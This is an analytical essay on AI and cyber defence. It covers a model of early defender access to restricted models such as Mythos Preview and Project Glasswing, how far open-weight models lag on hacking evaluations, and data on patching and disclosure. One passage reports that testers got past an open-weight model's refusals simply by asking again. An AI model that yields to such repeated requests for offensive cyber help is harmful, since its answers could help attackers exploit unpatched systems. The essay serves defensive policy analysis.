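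A robustness check varied the success rates at random, with 150 draws for each of the four upgrades between neighboring models. Giving defenders some early access was the lab's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of draws, and in 95 percent for the upgrade to Mythos Preview.

### Where the estimate is weak

The success rates are GPT-5.1's estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues had the model play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each read benchmark results and estimated how often a model would complete each step. The random draws reflect only the disagreement among these five personas, which all come from the same model and probably share its blind spots. So the 80 to 95 percent range is not the probability that early access is a good idea in reality.

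Even with modest errors in the rates, the attacker would still be ready before the defender. The five put the exploit rate for Mythos Preview at 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.08. At 0.18 the attacker would be ready in 8.8 rounds, and at 0.34 in 6.2, compared with 10.2 for the defender.

The assumption of seven-day rounds is a bigger problem. Landolt and colleagues have data on how long patches take to spread, but nothing similar supports a seven-day round for the other steps. At one attempt a week, an attacker with Mythos Preview would need almost four weeks to turn a known flaw into an exploit, which seems very slow for a model that can work around the clock. If both sides instead attempt a step every day, and installation still takes nine weeks, the defender ships the patch on day 10. An attacker with Opus 4.6 has an exploit ready on about day 12, when about 2 percent of users have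 installed the patch. Keeping attackers one generation behind then gains very little. To protect most users, the head start would have to keep attackers from exploiting the flaw until installation was nearly complete.

Installation probably also takes longer than the game assumes. The game treats 63 days as the time by which everyone has the patch, but the security firm Edgescan reported that figure as the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector. If users install a patch at a steady rate and take 63 days on average, the last user will install it on day 126. With weekly rounds, the whole process from search to last installation would then take about 197 days instead of 134.

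The attacker's shortcut may also be available earlier than in the game, where nobody can study a patch until it ships. Open-source developers often publish a fix in the program's code before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave such fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

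Landolt and colleagues say that no public data exist for the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and picked one at which the lab's best early-access window is neither zero nor the whole game. Some early access stayed optimal at every cost they tried for Mythos Preview, but the best length depends heavily on the cost chosen. At 0.145 per round, the 24-round window would be no better for the lab than immediate public release, though a shorter window might still be better. The cost includes only what the lab loses by waiting, not what the public loses, and a lab in a hurry may choose a shorter window than society would want.

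The game has no leaks and no rival labs, so attackers stay on the old model for as long as the lab decides. For illustration, suppose there is a 2 percent chance each week that attackers get full use of the new model. If the lab plans a 24-week head start, the chance of a leak during that time is about 38 percent, and the expected head start falls to about 19 weeks. A rival's release would also shorten the head start, and one is almost certain to happen eventually. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work, so estimates of the time available have to come from other evidence.

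### How far behind open-weight models are

A rival's closed model ends the head start only if attackers can get past the rival's safeguards. An open-weight model with the same abilities ends it for nearly everyone, because it has no lasting safeguards. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a reasonable measure of the longest head start a developer can count on.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated network attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In most of AISI's 2025 tests, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

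The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, which also implies a lag of four months. Lyptus Research measured models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human, and The Decoder reports that open models were about 5.7 months behind on this measure. The newest cybersecurity figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) places GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind closed models.

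The lag in general ability looks shorter. Epoch AI put it at four months on average in the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind as of December 3.

| Source | Open-weight model | What was compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
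| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity overall | 4 months |
| The Decoder | Open models as a group | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

The general figures are a poor substitute for the cybersecurity ones, because a model can be close to the frontier in most respects and still lag in cyber skills. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out in July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

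An attacker can also make up for an older model by running it longer. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. The length of tasks the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months. At that pace, a fivefold budget was worth about ten months of progress, which is longer than any lag in the table. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, and open models may gain less from a bigger budget, but they are often cheap to run. AISI estimates that a long network attack costs $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model doesn't get as far.

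### GLM-5.3 and uneven catching up

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 is the first open-weight model that people have seriously compared with Mythos Preview.

Lambert thinks it reached that level "by all measures". The lag of six to seven months that Barry gives seems to put it lower, but this depends on the starting date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October to March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement leads to January or February, when the best closed models were much weaker at hacking.

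Judging by its test scores, GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at building exploits. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, and 54.4 percent on a test of building exploits, compared with 78.0 percent.

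In the patching race, an attacker who finds flaws as well as Mythos Preview but builds exploits only as well as Opus 4.6 would be ready in about 10.4 rounds (1/0.31 + 1/0.14). The defender with Mythos Preview ships a patch in 10.2. An open model that caught up only on finding flaws would therefore remove nearly all of the defender's average lead, even though it still looked well behind on building exploits.

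GLM-5.3 also arrived quickly, two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to further training of the same base model and says that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Scores on exploit tests more than doubled. This is close to the sudden jump that Toner worried about. A jump like this could easily make a head start based on the average lag too short.

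### Checking Anthropic's forecast

On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. That implied a lead of about 8 to 14 months from the model's introduction in April. Three weeks after Anthropic's prediction, the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*).

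Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was a matter of weeks. AISI dates both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of AISI's full network attacks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the 32-step attack. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version of Mythos Preview also succeeded three times, and a newer version succeeded six times.

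Anthropic's forecast was about *many* companies, and on that measure it has held up better. By October, Google had a model that Mantell and Stewart rank as equal to Claude Fable 5.1 in general ability, and Z.ai had arguably reached the level of Mythos Preview too. So at least two and perhaps three other companies had such models before the forecast period began on December 2. Whether that counts as many is debatable, but the forecast looks somewhat too slow.

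Safeguards have a mixed record. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public with protections and reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cybersecurity limits, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai set up a verified-access program for its most sensitive cybersecurity functions and a group of launch partners, much as in Glasswing. But those controls apply only to Z.ai's own service. AISI found that refusals in recent open-weight models hardly hindered its tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again a few times.

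### A test network that didn't last

Meanwhile, frontier models kept improving. The network that Mythos Preview beat in April was small and weakly defended, so AISI spent five months building a much harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that Zero Energy follows many of the usual recommendations for defending a network, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no deliberate weak point.

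AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models broke in on every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still OpenAI's general model in August, had failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
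| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so the result doesn't mean that anyone can now break into a well-run company. Still, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, found a similar jump on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of Irregular's hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent, though neither solved any in the most difficult group.

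OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September, so about five months, roughly the length of the 24-round window, separated a model that could beat a weak network from one that could beat a hardened one. Landolt and colleagues consider a single release, after which the defender can finish patching before a stronger model arrives. In 2026, a defender who took the full 24 weeks to deal with what Mythos Preview could find would have finished in late September, after the release of a stronger model that could presumably find more. Defenders need a new head start for each generation of models, and these may overlap until defenders always have a backlog.

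### Comparing the two lengths

The measured lags in cybersecurity are four to seven months, or roughly 120 to 210 days. The 84-day window for one flaw fits comfortably within all of them. The 168-day window for two flaws fits within the longer estimates but not the four-month ones. A defender with three flaws would need about 213 days just to ship the patches at the game's pace, which uses up even the longest lag and leaves no time for users to install the last patch.

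Real software makers have far more than three flaws to fix, but they have more than one engineer and can run many AI agents at once. The game's numbers are best read as the time needed to fix each flaw in a queue. A company that can work on all its flaws in parallel might finish within the lag, but a project with one volunteer probably won't, however good the model is.

A defender's head start also depends on when it gets access. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, attackers had an open-weight equivalent from about August 28, roughly 143 days after the first Glasswing partners got access. The organizations that joined on June 2 had at most 87 days, just enough for the one-flaw window. Everyone else depended on patches from those two groups. If GLM-5.3 fell short of Mythos Preview, all of these defenders had longer.

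Anthropic restricted access for 63 days, which was shorter than either window in the game. But the head start, as the game uses the term, continued for as long as Fable 5's safeguards held and no equivalent was available elsewhere.

On current evidence, a head start of three or four months is realistic in cybersecurity, and six months is possible but risky to assume. Three or four months is probably enough to write and ship a patch for an urgent flaw, but probably too short for the average organization to install every patch, especially if Edgescan's 63 days are a true average and many systems take twice as long.

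### What to measure

These comparisons are rough because the time defenders need comes from a language model's estimates, while the time they have comes from test scores on unrelated tasks. It would be much better to measure both on the same flaws.

Researchers could take a sample of flaws that defenders found with a restricted model and start a clock for each on the day of discovery. Every week they would record what share of the affected systems had the fix installed. Whenever a new open-weight model came out, they would run it on the old, unpatched software in a sealed environment, with a budget that a criminal group could afford, and record which of the flaws it could find and exploit by itself. The remaining exposure on any date would be:

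exposure = Σ over flaws an open model can exploit of (share of systems without the fix)

Suppose an open-weight model can exploit 50 of the 100 flaws in the sample on the day it comes out. If the fix for each of those 50 has reached 60 percent of systems, exposure is 50 × 0.4 = 20. If the fixes have reached 90 percent, exposure is 5. A developer could set an acceptable level of exposure in advance and check whether the head start had been long enough to reach that level.

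Nobody seems to have published such a measurement, though parts of it exist. Ament and colleagues tested an open-weight model against real Firefox flaws, and companies like Edgescan collect data on how quickly organizations fix flaws. A trusted body would need to run the test, because a list of unpatched flaws is valuable to attackers. The test would also have to withhold information about the fixes from the model and exclude any flaws that became public before the model finished training. Otherwise the model might remember a flaw, and the test would overstate how close attackers were to catching up.

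## What early access has produced in Project Glasswing

Nobody has published such a measurement for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program, but existing records give part of the answer. Public databases of the flaws that its largest members have disclosed suggest that these firms found many more flaws than before and kept fixing them at their usual pace. Anthropic also counts the flaws it has reported to open-source projects, and most of those flaws still have no known fix.

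### Large firms searching their own code

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 firms with early access to Mythos Preview: Anthropic itself, its eleven outside launch partners, and IBM, which joined in May. He used the software industry's public records of disclosed flaws, which give each flaw an identifier, a date and a list of affected products. Firms usually publish a record together with a fix. Mosk compared the growth in the 13 firms' disclosures with the growth at 267 Chinese firms between October 2025 and September 2026:

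log(1 + disclosures) = firm's usual level + month's general level + β × access

Access is 1 in months when a firm has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth at firms with access. Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month on top of the usual 29. The sample has only 13 firms, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 240 percent.

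Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that would do the most damage to a system, rose about two and a half times. The additional disclosures don't seem to be old reports that the firms had held back, because the median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22.

Microsoft and Google account for roughly 70 percent of the raw increase in monthly disclosures, but disclosures at the Linux Foundation, the member closest to volunteer-run software, fell from about 16 a month to about 11.

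The clearest sign that the model itself helped is that the average firm's own staff found about 32 flaws a month, up from 4. But this explains only about a third of the raw increase. Outside finders account for about two fifths, and the rest has no recorded finder. Most outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview, so some of the growth would probably have happened without the program.

### Why Chinese firms are the comparison group

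Chinese-owned companies make a more reliable comparison with Glasswing members than other firms do. Anthropic had barred them from all its models since September 2025, so none could have joined. Other firms might be among the roughly 150 organizations that Anthropic admitted in June without naming them. Chinese firms also make similar products, such as phones, operating systems and network equipment.

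But they differ from the Glasswing firms in other ways. The 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk names disclosed an average of 5 flaws a month before the launch. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for more than 40 percent of the group's disclosures. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the effect of Mythos Preview would have looked too large.

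Mosk finds no sign that Chinese disclosure of flaws fell after the launch. Chinese firms published an average of 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46 before the launch, and more independent researchers got credit for finding flaws in Chinese products. He cannot rule out that the Chinese authorities kept some flaws out of every public database.

A bigger problem is that Chinese firms had no access to any of the leading US models, not only Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, and the Glasswing firms could use it too. When Mosk allows for a separate jump in disclosures from February onward, the increase he attributes to Mythos Preview falls from 120 percent to about 63 percent. The lower figure may be too low, because some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and he counts any March increase as part of the earlier jump.

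Mosk also compares the 13 firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms and finds an increase of about 40 percent. This comparison covers only the first two months, because it has to stop in May, before Anthropic expanded the program. It may also understate the effect, because Anthropic gave more than 40 unnamed organizations access at the launch, and some of the 26 firms could be among them. Early access almost certainly increased disclosures, but the effect could easily be closer to 50 percent than to 120 percent.

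### Whether the firms kept up with fixes

If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, fixes should start to take longer. Mosk looked for this in reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers. He found no slowdown at the Glasswing firms relative to other firms, and his estimate rules out one of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also kept shipping fixes for the 13 firms' flaws, a median of one day after publication.

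However, before the Glasswing firms had access, they typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw reported through this program, and they fixed only 28 percent within 90 days. They may be faster with flaws their own staff find.

The data also leave out flaws that firms have not yet fixed and disclosed, so they would not show a growing backlog, which probably exists. Anthropic said that by May 22 about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Mosk measures an increase of about 470 additional disclosures a month across his 13 firms. These numbers cover different groups, and a company that repairs its own online service may have no reason to publish a record. But the gap is so large that Mosk thinks a shortage of people to fix flaws may be holding back disclosures.

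### What attackers did with the disclosures

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and many users install patches late, so more disclosures could lead to more attacks. To check this, Mosk used two catalogs of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one from the US cybersecurity agency and one from the security firm VulnCheck.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, mainly because the Glasswing firms were disclosing many more flaws that attackers weren't using. The number of exploited flaws did not change measurably relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, so the lower share does not show that attacks fell by two-thirds.

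Suppose attackers exploit 14 of every 1,000 disclosed flaws, and disclosures then rise by 120 percent with no change in attacks. The exploited share would fall from 1.4 percent to about 0.6 percent (14 in 2,200), even though no attacks had been prevented.

The extra disclosures didn't produce a visible wave of attacks, which is still good news. But exploitation is so rare that Mosk could detect a twofold increase in attacks on these firms but could easily miss a smaller change. The comparison with Chinese firms is also weak here, because researchers notice attacks on Chinese products much later. Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation is 175 days for Chinese firms and zero days for the Glasswing firms. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

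Early access could also prevent attacks by letting defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. If it does, the number of zero-days should fall. It hasn't yet, but the 13 firms together have only about four a month, and most of the zero-days attackers used in mid-2026 were probably developed before the launch.

Mosk's exploitation data cover flaws published up to August, and the count of exploited flaws includes only those published by May. GLM-5.3, the open-weight rival to Mythos Preview, could not be downloaded until the end of August. The results therefore come from a period when most attackers had nothing comparable to Mythos Preview, and a developer deciding on a release cannot use them to judge how well the new patches would hold up afterward.

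### Where outside researchers went

Large software makers pay bug bounties to outside researchers who find flaws in their code. When a company's own staff have a much better model than outsiders do, outsiders gain less from searching its code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024 and compared those who had worked on Glasswing firms' code with those who had worked on other code.

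After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such background would have, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were about as likely as before to be active in any given month, so they seem to have moved to other code instead of quitting.

This matters for the complaint that Glasswing favored large firms, because if skilled people move to software that the partners don't make, some of the benefit reaches companies outside the program. The drop is small, though, at about one flaw every two years for the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code. Their reports to those firms may also have been declining before the launch, so the program might not explain the whole drop.

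Total outside reports to the Glasswing firms nonetheless roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited findings in 2024. These newcomers may include the bug hunters Stamos described, who use public models, though Mosk does not observe which tools the newcomers used.

### Reports to open-source projects

Anthropic has itself been using Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. By May 22 the models had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious (high or critical severity). People had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75.

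Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The serious flaws that were patched took two weeks on average to fix.

The first reason amounted to a forecast that many more patches would arrive soon, and that forecast can now be checked. The May figures for flaws of all severities come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quotes the dashboard. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports to open-source projects.

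| | May 22 | November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of patches rose, and the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled. But Anthropic sent between six and seven additional reports for every additional patch, so the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled.

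Maintainers needing more time explains at most part of why so many flaws remained unpatched. By November, the 90 days had run out for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, they would cover only 39 percent. The real share could be higher if Anthropic missed many fixes that maintainers didn't announce, or if many of the early reports were duplicates. It could also be much lower, since some of the patches must have been for later reports.

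### VulnCheck's count

A week after the November update, VulnCheck published a harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It reports that maintainers had fixed only 217 of the 37,966 findings. Poireault (2026) reported the 217 figure in the trade press, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its post ends with an advertisement for its products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. That is a reason to read its conclusions carefully, but its numbers match Anthropic's.

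The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, a list of individual findings with most details hidden until the private repair period ends. The dashboard's 629 includes every patch Anthropic knows about. The ledger has lagged behind the dashboard from the start. In June it listed 27 fixes, according to VulnCheck, when the dashboard had already counted 97 patches. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger in early September and 421 on the dashboard.

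The dashboard shows 208 more flaws fixed between September and November, which undermines VulnCheck's most damaging claim, that maintainers fixed just 15 more in that period. The ledger probably marks a finding as fixed only once Anthropic can reveal its details, which would explain the difference, though Anthropic doesn't say so directly.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Maintainers have patched at least 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a fix rate of 0.6 percent, but that denominator includes unreported flaws, which maintainers can't fix. The higher rate is still poor, and Anthropic is responsible for much of the remaining gap because it has reported fewer than one in seven of its candidates.

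VulnCheck also seems to misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as flaws that other people found while Anthropic was holding them unreported. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Elsewhere in the ledger, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for the underlying worry.

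VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the reports is stronger. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of the findings that outside security firms reviewed were real, but those firms had reviewed only 6,376 findings, about 17 percent of the total. The 94.2 percent also includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. If half of those unchecked reports were wrong, about 18 percent of the genuine flaws reported would have been patched, instead of 12 percent.

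The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have had a worse experience. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity, and had yet to assess 9. More generally, Claude has rated flaws as more severe than software maintainers have. Among flaws that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers.

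VulnCheck has separately tracked 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and attackers have exploited two of them. VulnCheck thinks this casts doubt on how dangerous the discoveries are, but the number would also be low if defenders had found the flaws before attackers did, which was the purpose of the program. Two is also not unusually low. In Mosk's data, attackers exploit about 1 percent of all disclosed flaws within three months, which would mean four or five out of 442. At that rate, there would be two or fewer almost a fifth of the time by chance, and many of the 442 have not been public for long.

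### Why the two records look so different

Mosk's findings and Anthropic's dashboard can both be right because they describe different populations. Mosk studied firms that mostly fix their own products with paid staff. The dashboard tracks reports that an outsider sends to open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers who did not ask for the search.

Mozilla's experience suggests that having security staff matters more than whether the code is open. Its Firefox browser is open source, but Mozilla has its own security engineers. While testing Mythos Preview, they found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for Firefox 150. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which Opus 4.6 found 22 in two weeks. The two searches probably differed in effort as well as in the model, so the twelvefold difference is only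 a rough guide to how much better Mythos Preview was.

Defenders may not need a restricted model to patch vulnerabilities quickly. Anthropic also sells a security tool to businesses, which used it with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. That is over three times as many patches as the open-source effort had by November. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses fixing their own code.

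Volunteers can also respond well to outside reports. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search of open-source software that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. He credits his team's checks before sending each report. Anthropic sent a similar number of reports per project, between seven and eight on average, so the volume from one sender may not be the main problem. But Cornelißen's results are self-reported, and the projects Anthropic searches may get many more reports from other people.

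Anthropic's latest solution leaves more of the checking to maintainers. In October, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a free scanner that sends projects its findings without human review, because the company could not check them fast enough. According to the *OSS Scanner* page, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It should help those projects but does little for a volunteer who is already behind.

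Anthropic's larger totals count vulnerabilities that someone has verified as real, but don't show how many have been fixed. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's October statement that partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's open-source scanning had verified another 5,500 by October, and together these included more than 33,000 serious flaws. The partner figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

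### How much credit the results justify

Large firms with paid security staff have earned some credit. A developer could reasonably assume that they will keep patching the flaws they disclose at about their usual speed, even when a new model doubles the number of those flaws. It should not assume that they have fixed the 129,000 flaws in Anthropic's total, or that a head start of three or four months is enough to fix most of them. Before they had access, these firms typically took about that long to fix a single flaw reported from outside.

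The evidence supports very little credit for open-source projects that depend on volunteers. As far as Anthropic knows, maintainers had patched at most 39 percent of the early reports after more than five months. That is below the 62.5 percent chance that the promised defense needed in the earlier example. A developer could still give credit to individual projects that have a good record or receive money for the work.

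None of this evidence supports credit for users, because it doesn't show whether they installed the fixes. Mosk observed only when firms shipped them, and Anthropic warns that its own count has the same limit. Suppose an attacker's model can exploit 100 flaws in a large firm's products, the firm has patched 80 of them, and the average customer has installed 70 percent of those patches. That customer is protected against 56 of the flaws. With the same installation rate, the average user of a volunteer project with Anthropic's 12 percent patch rate would be protected against about 8.

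Some of the missing data should be fairly easy to get. Anthropic already surveys its partners, so it could ask how many verified flaws they have fixed and how long the fixes took. It could also publish the share of open-source reports with a patch after 90 and 180 days, separately for checked and unchecked reports. If most checked reports had a patch within 180 days, volunteers would deserve much more credit than they would get based on the 12 percent figure. Companies that update their software automatically could report how many machines have each patch. The hardest question is whether these patches reduce attacks once attackers have similar models. Mosk could begin to answer it by repeating his exploitation analysis with flaws disclosed after August 2026.

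## Fixing flaws before they become public

People who find a flaw in someone else's software usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker privately and publish the details only after a fix or a deadline. Until the flaw is fixed, anyone else who finds it can exploit it. An AI developer that wants credit for the flaws its model has found therefore has to work out which step of the process makes an attack less likely.

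### From discovery to installation

For a flaw that an AI model finds, the process has seven steps:

1. The model flags a possible flaw and estimates how serious it is.
2. People check the finding. At Anthropic, staff or one of six outside security firms reproduce the problem, reassess its severity and look for an existing fix.
3. The finder sends the software's maintainers a private report.
4. The maintainers do their own check, then write and test a patch. PHP is a programming language that runs behind roughly 70 percent of websites, and its security team gives no verdict until a member has read the report and tried to reproduce the flaw, according to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*.
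5. The maintainers release the patch, sometimes after giving large users an early copy.
6. The maintainers or the finder publish a description of the flaw, with an identifier so that everyone can refer to the same one.
7. Users install the patch.

The usual deadline for publishing a flaw is 90 days. If the maker finishes a patch sooner, the finder typically publishes about 45 days after the patch comes out, which gives users time to install it. Anthropic follows this practice. In its May update, it describes the 90 days as starting when a flaw is discovered, but maintainers get the full period only if it starts when the flaw is reported to them.

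Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, also gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw but waits only 30 days after a patch before publishing details. In July 2025 it began a trial of announcing, within a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline fell, without describing the flaw. Google extended the trial to Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding flaws. OpenAI's June 2025 policy sets no deadline by default because the company expected its models to find complex flaws that would take longer to fix properly.

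Forty-five days is short compared with the time users take to install a patch. If they install it at a steady rate and take 63 days on average, the Edgescan figure, only about 36 percent have it after 45 days.

### Why have a deadline at all

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator who sets the deadline for publishing a flaw and a software maker who decides when to patch it. The maker bears the full cost of hurrying but only part of its customers' losses, so it tends to patch later than would be best for everyone. The threat of publication makes delay more expensive for the maker. But publishing too early exposes customers before there is a patch, so the best deadline lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy.

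An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Writing a patch in t weeks costs the maker 144/t units. Customers lose 1 unit a week while the flaw is secret and 10 a week once it is public but unpatched. The maker bears a quarter of those losses, for instance through lost sales.

| Deadline | Patch ready | Cost of writing the patch | Customers' losses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
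| None | Week 24 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| 12 weeks | Week 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Immediate publication | Week 7.6 | 19 | 76 | 95 |

The best deadline here is twelve weeks. If AI helps attackers find the flaw themselves, and customers lose 4 units a week even while it is officially secret, the best deadline falls to about 7.6 weeks. It falls further if AI also makes patches easier to write.

All of this assumes that the maker can respond to pressure. A volunteer with no customers and no spare time may need 24 weeks whatever the deadline is. In that case, a 12-week deadline leaves the flaw public and unpatched for 12 weeks, and the total rises from 30 to 138. Many open-source projects that receive AI-generated reports are probably closer to this case than to the one Arora and colleagues had in mind. That is an argument for OpenAI's open-ended timelines, at least for those projects.

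*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) questioned whether looking for flaws is worthwhile. A fix prevents attacks only if attackers would otherwise have found the same flaw, and publishing the flaw puts everyone who has not installed the patch at greater risk. According to Landolt and colleagues, Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws made software substantially better.

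Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers will find 10 of them over the next year. If defenders fix 50 at random, attackers can expect to find 9.5 instead of 10, and the fixes also reveal 50 flaws that still work against anyone slow to update. If AI lets defenders fix 800, attackers can expect to find only 2. Rescorla's objection is therefore weaker against a thorough AI search than it was against slow human ones. It is weaker still if attackers and defenders use similar models, since they will tend to find the same flaws, and each fix is then more likely to remove one that attackers would have found. That overlap also makes keeping flaws secret less reliable.

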